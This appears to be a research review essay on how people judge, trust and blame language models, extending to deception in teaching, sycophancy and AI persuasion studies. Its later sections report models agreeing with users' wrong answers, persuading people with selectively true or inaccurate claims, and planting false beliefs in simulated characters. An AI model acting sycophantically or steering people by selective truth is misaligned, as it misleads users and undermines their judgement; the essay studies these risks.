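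When people were asked separately whether ChatGPT was conscious, about 43 percent gave the lowest possible rating. Those who gave higher ratings said they trusted ChatGPT more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice. Surveys that measure only how much people say they trust AI could therefore be misleading about how people behave.

These are correlations, and causation could run the other way, since someone who has found ChatGPT's advice useful may credit it with intelligence for that reason. Chen and colleagues did change people's beliefs and found little effect on reliance. Their companion video raised ratings of both cognitive and emotional capacities, and if these affect reliance in opposite ways, the effects may have cancelled out. Or the change in beliefs, half a point on a seven-point scale, may have been too small to affect reliance.

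### Judging whether an answer is right

To learn from a machine, people need to know when to believe it, which is harder than deciding how much to trust it on average. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now out of date. The study compared people's estimates with each model's internal confidence, a probability calculated from its output that users don't normally see.

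One measure, calibration error, sorts the answers into groups by how confident people were and compares that confidence with the results:

error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share that were right|

Suppose someone judges 40 answers. She gives 30 of them a 90 percent chance of being right, and 18 are right. She gives the other 10 a 60 percent chance, and 6 are right. Her error is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.225, all of it from overconfidence about the first group.

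People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions the main cause was overconfidence. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. Someone with a fair idea of the models' usual accuracy could still have overestimated it on these questions.

That doesn't explain a second result, that people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time, compared with only 59 or 60 percent for people's confidence and 50 percent for guessing. The models had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

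Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants didn't know the subjects well, so a longer explanation may have looked like a sign of knowledge without giving them anything they could check.

People were less confident in an answer when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues afterwards selected the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers didn't test a model that chose its wording to match its confidence, but the result suggests that honest statements of doubt would help.

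In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes another experiment with a similar result. Explanations made people give more weight to ChatGPT's numerical estimates, unless the explanation suggested that the estimate was poor.

### From one right answer to the next

People also use a model's answer to one question to guess how it will do on others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate.

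For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, shouldn't affect anyone's view of a model's arithmetic. When people did revise their estimates, the changes were predictable, and wrong answers tended to affect them more than right ones.

These habits work well for judging people, whose abilities tend to go together in familiar ways, but they can fail for a language model. In one example, Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question about how a rise in income affects saving. People who saw this became more confident that it could also work out

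((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

The first bracket comes to 3 and the second to −6, so the answer is −3. The model got it wrong.

Bayes' rule shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman at first thinks the model is equally likely to be good or bad at sums. Among people, 80 percent of those who are good at sums would get the economics question right, but only 10 percent of those who are bad at them would. If she assumes the model is like a person, its right answer raises the odds that it is good at sums to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 percent. But a model that is bad at sums might have learned from thousands of economics textbooks how such questions are usually answered, and so get this one right 60 percent of the time. The odds are then only 8 to 6, or 57 percent.

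She now has to decide whether to let the model do her accounts. Suppose she gains 1 point for each sum it gets right and loses 4 for each one it gets wrong, and that a model good at sums always gets them right while a bad one never does. She should use it only if she is at least 80 percent sure that it is good. She is 89 percent sure, so she expects to gain about 0.4 points per sum. The true probability is 57 percent, which gives an average loss of about 1.1 points per sum. She calculated correctly but started from a wrong belief about how abilities go together in this kind of machine.

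For the same reason, a more capable model can be worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees that the first model is limited will give it only arithmetic problems, and it will always be right. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem will probably trust it with all three kinds of problem. If she gives it equal numbers of each, it will get a third of them wrong.

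The researchers tested eight models to see whether stronger ones mislead people more. They used a small network trained on their survey to estimate what people would expect from each model. Of the eight, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best when users would rely on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst when users had to be 99 percent sure. The scores in the second case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so this is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more.

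Newer models are much better at simple sums, and people have had two more years to learn what to expect. But models' abilities are still uneven. LoGos, for example, chose a good Go move and then misnamed it.

### Do language models have beliefs?

People who misjudge what a model can do might still be right that it has a mind of some kind. Shevlin asks whether language models believe and want things, and whether it is appropriate to talk as if they do. He sets aside whether they are conscious.

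Some critics answer no to both, on the grounds that a language model only predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that describing a model in terms of word prediction doesn't by itself rule out beliefs, because the same complex system can have several correct descriptions. For example, a scientist can explain how a person detects cold in terms of the firing rates of nerve cells, but the person has still noticed the cold.

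The mechanism matters for some mental states. Some people report having no mental images, yet they can solve puzzles that involve rotating a shape in the mind. Psychologists conclude that these people solve the puzzles without imagery rather than with a different kind of imagery. Shevlin calls concepts like mental imagery "deep" because they depend on how the mind does something, and he puts pain and nausea in the same group. Belief is shallower, since we say a friend believes eating meat is wrong because she avoids it and campaigns against it, without knowing anything about her brain.

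The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that to have beliefs is roughly to be something whose behaviour we can usefully explain and predict by attributing beliefs to it. Someone does this when they correctly predict ChatGPT's reply by expecting it to try to be helpful. Dennett denied that such beliefs are just a convenient fiction, because they pick out real patterns in behaviour. But we can also predict a chess computer's moves by saying it "wants" to protect its queen, and many people think Dennett's view counts too many things as having beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a belief must have a particular internal structure, so a system could behave as if it had beliefs without having any.

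On the role-play view, which Shevlin develops from work by Shanahan and colleagues, people can treat a chatbot like a character in a novel, attributing beliefs and desires to it to follow what it does without thinking those states are real. The view best explains some of the stranger things models produce. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its offices, the model wrote that it had visited an address in person and offered to make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie. Someone who read this as a character's line would not have expected a delivery.

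Shevlin has two objections to the role-play view. Companies design companion apps to make users forget they are dealing with a character, so the role-play attitude is hard to keep up. Role-play also normally needs an actor, whose real intentions explain why the character sounds angry. If a language model has no beliefs or goals, something else has to explain why its character behaves so coherently. One possible explanation is that the model recombines patterns from text by people who did have beliefs. Shevlin thinks this suits older models, which drifted between voices, better than current ones, which keep a stable personality while they search the web, take in new information and work with other programs. His argument challenges the role-play view but doesn't refute it, since training might produce stable behaviour without producing beliefs.

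He therefore takes seriously a third possibility, that language models are "minimal cognitive agents" with real but limited beliefs and desires, and perhaps little else. Belief would then be a matter of degree in several ways, such as how beliefs respond to evidence and how freely they combine with other beliefs. Human beliefs vary in these ways too. A religious conviction is very different from a belief about where the glasses are. Some patients with a rare delusion are sure that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they don't work out what would follow from this.

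Part of this dispute can be tested. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that a meeting has moved to Thursday. If the assistant then changes the train booking, warns a colleague and declines another invitation for Thursday, "it believes the meeting is on Thursday" is a useful summary of what it will do. If it gives the new date when asked but books the train for Wednesday, the summary is misleading. Dennett would count predictive success as enough for belief, while Fodor would still want to know what was happening inside the assistant.

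Public opinion doesn't quite match any of these positions. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, people gave language models an average rating above 5 out of 7 for a group of capacities that included knowing and remembering things, but about 2 for a group that included having thoughts, intentions and beliefs. Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it, so people may have meant only that the models contain information, as an encyclopedia does. But Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries in which about a third had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious.

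### Who gets the blame?

Beliefs about a machine's mind may also affect who people hold responsible when it makes a mistake. Much of the evidence comes from studies of cars. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people judged mistakes by automated cars and by human drivers. People took the difficulty of the situation into account for both, but they blamed the automated car more whether the situation was easy or hard.

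This could be because people see the car as an agent that made a bad decision, or just because they expect more of a machine, as they would of a lift or a pacemaker. Comparing cars with drivers can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failure. They also gave more blame or credit to a robot that acted by itself, even when its independence had no direct effect on the result.

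*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) directly measured how much of a mind people perceived in an AI. Participants read about several incidents and divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who saw more agency in the AI gave it more of the responsibility (a correlation of 0.36) and gave the company less (−0.19). Those who saw more capacity for experience in the AI showed a similar pattern.

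The AI's average share was still only about 8 percent, compared with 40 percent for the programmer and 35 percent for the company. Because the shares had to add up to 100, anyone who gave the AI more had to give someone else less. Separate ratings for each party would show more clearly whether people excuse the company or give it a smaller share only because the total is fixed.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) used separate ratings, from 0 to 100, for the driver, the car and the manufacturer. As the title indicates, people blamed drivers even when the driver couldn't reasonably have avoided the crash. Seeing the car as partly responsible evidently doesn't always stop people from blaming the driver.

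If seeing a mind in a machine does move blame away from its maker, companies that present their products as companions could benefit when something goes wrong. Chen and colleagues' videos would be a good way to test whether blame moves in this way. Participants could watch one, read about a chatbot that taught a student something false, and then rate how much blame the chatbot, the company and the student each deserve.

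## What happens when the teacher or the learner is not cooperative?

Most models of teaching described so far assume that the teacher and the learner both want the learner to reach the truth. Under that assumption, a child can conclude that a toy does nothing beyond what the teacher showed. Gweon and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher may instead be ignorant, or may be malicious and want to mislead the learner.

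A minus sign is enough to turn the helpful teacher in Shafto and colleagues' equations into a deceiver. The helpful teacher favours demonstrations that raise L(*h* | *d*), the learner's confidence in the truth *h* after seeing demonstration *d*. A deceiver wants that confidence to be low, so she chooses according to

T(*d* | *h*) ∝ L(*h* | *d*)^(−1)

Suppose again that a toy has two functions. If the learner thinks the demonstration is accidental, the helpful teacher shows only one function a quarter of the time. The deceiver has the opposite preferences, so she shows only one function three-quarters of the time, though nothing she shows is false.

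Trust makes a learner easier to mislead, because he draws the same quick conclusions from a dishonest teacher's examples as from an honest one's. A learner who sees one function by accident is 67 percent sure that there is no other, but one who is shown it by a teacher he expects to be helpful is 80 percent sure.

Suspicion can also reduce how much the learner learns. If he thinks the teacher is as likely to be a deceiver as a helper, seeing one function leaves him 67 percent sure that there is no other, so he learns no more from the lesson than he would from seeing the function triggered by accident. But if she shows him both functions, her motives don't matter, because he can see for himself that both work.

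### People who mislead machines

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from what people wrote to it online. Some users taught it to post abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it almost immediately. Gweon and colleagues describe such incidents as failures to consider the intentions behind the data. A filter for abusive language might have prevented much of the damage without any model of users' intentions, but it wouldn't stop lies written in polite language. Gweon and colleagues also give a harder case, in which a system that learns continuously detects a sudden surge in a keyword and has to decide whether it is breaking news or an attack.

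Suppose ten accounts report that a bridge has closed. If the reports are independent, and each is four times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open, together they multiply the odds of a closure by about a million. If one honest person runs all ten accounts, the reports together multiply the odds by only four. If that person would have posted them whether or not the bridge was closed, they don't change the odds. The learner's estimate of who wrote the reports, and why, therefore matters far more than the number of reports.

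People judge all the time whether to believe what others tell them. Sperber and colleagues (2010) called this epistemic vigilance. They argued that people check whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and how well the content fits with what they already believe.

The toy example shows how a learner could do this with Bayes' rule. He starts with a 10 percent suspicion that his teacher is a deceiver. She shows him one function, and he later finds a second. A deceiver was three times as likely as a helpful teacher to leave it out, so his suspicion rises to 25 percent, and a second such omission would raise it to 50 percent. However, a teacher who didn't know about the second function would always have left it out, so ignorance explains the omission even better than deception does. To tell ignorance from deception, he needs evidence about what she knew.

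The treasure-hunt model by Ying and colleagues already infers what another character knows and wants, and uses this to decide whom to watch. But no character in the game gained anything by misleading the player. If a character's possible goals included sending the player to the wrong wizard, the game would test how well the player guards against being misled.

Language models have often given too much weight to what users tell them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites several studies from 2025. In one, by Wang and colleagues, a user's remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with a wrong answer 64 percent of the time on average. In another, by Fanous and colleagues, models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in about 15 percent of cases after the user disagreed.

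A more vigilant model would consider how the user could know. A user who corrects the date of his own meeting is probably right, while one who disputes a multiplication probably isn't. But misjudging the user may not be why the models agreed. Wang and colleagues traced the agreement to late stages of the network's processing, where the user's opinion overrode facts the model had learned. In that case, better judgement about sources wouldn't help unless training also stopped rewarding agreement.

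### Machines that persuade people

Language models are now very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

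The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 6.0 points further than they did. Many of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The researchers also tested an AI limited to writing at roughly the same length and speed as the debaters.

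| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

With these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied, although the length limits may have restricted other things too.

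Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether the AI modelled its listeners. The limited AI may have understood them as well as the debaters did, or neither may have needed to understand them. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts. One explanation the researchers offer is that more claims give a listener a better chance of hearing the argument that suits him. If so, an AI that doesn't know which argument will suit a listener can compensate by offering many.

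The listeners were poor at telling when a persuasive partner was misleading them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the partner had made things up.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When people had another £1 to share about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

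### A target that rhetoric can't move

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of the listener's mind more directly. A persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, so there are nine facts, and the target doesn't know four of them. The target starts out preferring a different proposal, but would switch to the persuader's after learning two particular facts. If it learned all four, it would choose the third proposal.

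The persuader therefore succeeds by telling the truth selectively. Suppose the target wants fast AI development, safety and public trust, and initially prefers proposal C. The persuader says that proposal A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, so the target switches to A. The persuader doesn't mention that proposal B both speeds up development and increases trust. The target would have chosen B if it had known this.

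In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to facts. It answered questions about its views truthfully but gave no information unless asked. The persuaders were people or OpenAI's o3. They could see the target's knowledge and preferences in half the games and had to find them out in the other half. Later experiments replaced the program with people, who either played a role with fixed values or acted on their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

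| Target | o3, had to find out | o3, could see | People, had to find out | People, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out the program's knowledge and preferences, it persuaded the program no more often than revealing facts at random would have. Yet it persuaded about half of the people playing a role, even though it asked them fewer than one question in every two games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program only 2 percent of the time. Modelling the listener was therefore not the main cause of o3's success with people.

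Some of that success was harmless. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people may have switched as a favour to the persuader. People also volunteered information that the program would not have revealed. o3's failure with the program doesn't prove that o3 couldn't model a mind, because it may have struggled to plan several steps ahead or to deal with such an unhelpful partner.

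Information about the listener can still make a persuader more effective. With people who acted on their own values, o3's success rate rose from 43 to 94 percent when it could see their answers to a survey about those values. But this comparison included only 41 games, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

A model can also change beliefs without arguing. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as giving one character a false belief about where an object is. The models had to do this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, a model could let Sally see a clock in the cupboard, send her away and then move the clock.

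GPT-5 achieved about 80 percent of the goals that involved false beliefs, and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. In 74 of these 440 tasks, it produced the right beliefs but failed a set of questions about them. Like people, all the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, though the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other models. Slater and colleagues see this general pattern as a good sign for safety.

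This task requires keeping track of beliefs more directly than ordinary persuasion does, but the researchers acknowledge that a model could use shortcuts. The models' success also varied more than people's when the same puzzle was given a different setting, such as a wedding instead of a hotel. The result doesn't contradict o3's failure with the program, because GPT-5 decided what the characters saw and they obeyed every instruction, so it never had to discover what anyone thought.

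### Telling people what they already think

A sycophantic system gives answers that match what the user believes, even when those beliefs are false. It can do this without aiming to mislead the user, who may sincerely want to learn. Developers who train a model on people's ratings will reward agreement if raters like it.

Batista and Griffiths show how this could mislead even a perfectly rational person. A user forms a guess from what he has seen so far, *d*₀, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the world. A sycophantic one replies with an example *d*₁ that fits his guess, and he treats it as independent evidence. Averaged over many users, who make different guesses in proportion to how plausible they are, the result is

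E[P(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = P(*h* | *d*₀)

If users keep receiving examples that fit their guesses, the conversation brings them as a group no closer to the truth. If 20 in 100 guess correctly at the start, about 20 in 100 will do so afterwards. But each user will tend to become surer of his guess.

They tested this with a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess "numbers that go up by two". Suppose 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under "even numbers that go up by two" as under "any even numbers", because far fewer sequences fit the narrower rule. A user who is undecided between the two will favour the narrower rule by 10 to 1 after one such example and by 100 to 1 after a second, whereas the sequence 2-8-14 would have ruled it out.

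The 557 participants each had three rounds with a version of GPT-5.1, which supplied a new sequence after hearing their guess.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions, but told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

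People did as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with one instructed to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. The proposed mechanism is less certain than this result, because the difference between confirming and contradicting the guess wasn't statistically significant. The chatbot also didn't need to infer anyone's beliefs, since participants typed them in. With no special instructions, it may simply have continued 2-4-6 in the most obvious way.

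The same paper summarises two studies from 2025 on less artificial subjects. Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that people rated themselves as more intelligent afterwards. Cheng and colleagues found that such conversations made people more certain they were right in personal conflicts and less willing to repair them. In both studies, people preferred or trusted the sycophantic systems, which gives companies a reason to keep offering such systems.

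### Does cooperation make the skill safer?

Gweon and colleagues suggest that the cooperative nature of inferential social learning may help limit the risks of socially intelligent machines, but they don't develop the argument. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) argues that the ability to infer what people think can help or harm them. A system that infers what a user doesn't know can skip what they already understand, or withhold whatever would change their mind, and the user will find it hard to notice the omission. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) adds invasion of privacy to the risks.

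The teaching equations support Street, because a helpful teacher and a deceiver use the same estimate of what the learner will conclude and differ only in what they want the learner to conclude. If a tutor works out that a pupil adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, it can explain common denominators, or it can praise the wrong answer and earn a better rating. A more accurate model of the learner doesn't make a teacher cooperative, because cooperation depends on the teacher's goal.

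The claim by Gweon and colleagues is more plausible as advice about design. An assistance game gives the machine no reason to deceive the person it helps. But developers train real systems on substitutes for what people want, such as ratings, and a user's wishes can conflict. Street gives the example of someone who wants to vote for the candidate who would do most for his community but prefers answers that don't challenge his political views. A machine that cooperates by giving him those answers makes it harder for him to identify that candidate.

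Better models of other minds could also protect learners, since a person or machine that can infer a source's motives is harder to fool. But people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could rarely tell when a partner was making things up, and most of the AI persuasion shown so far doesn't depend on the AI understanding the people it persuades. Preventing language models from modelling their users would therefore leave much of today's risk in place and make the models worse tutors.

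A persuasion trial could measure how much modelling the listener adds to an AI's persuasiveness by giving the same AI the listener's real profile, another person's profile or no profile. If the real profile made no difference, limits on the length and number of messages would probably protect people better than limits on what an AI may infer about them.
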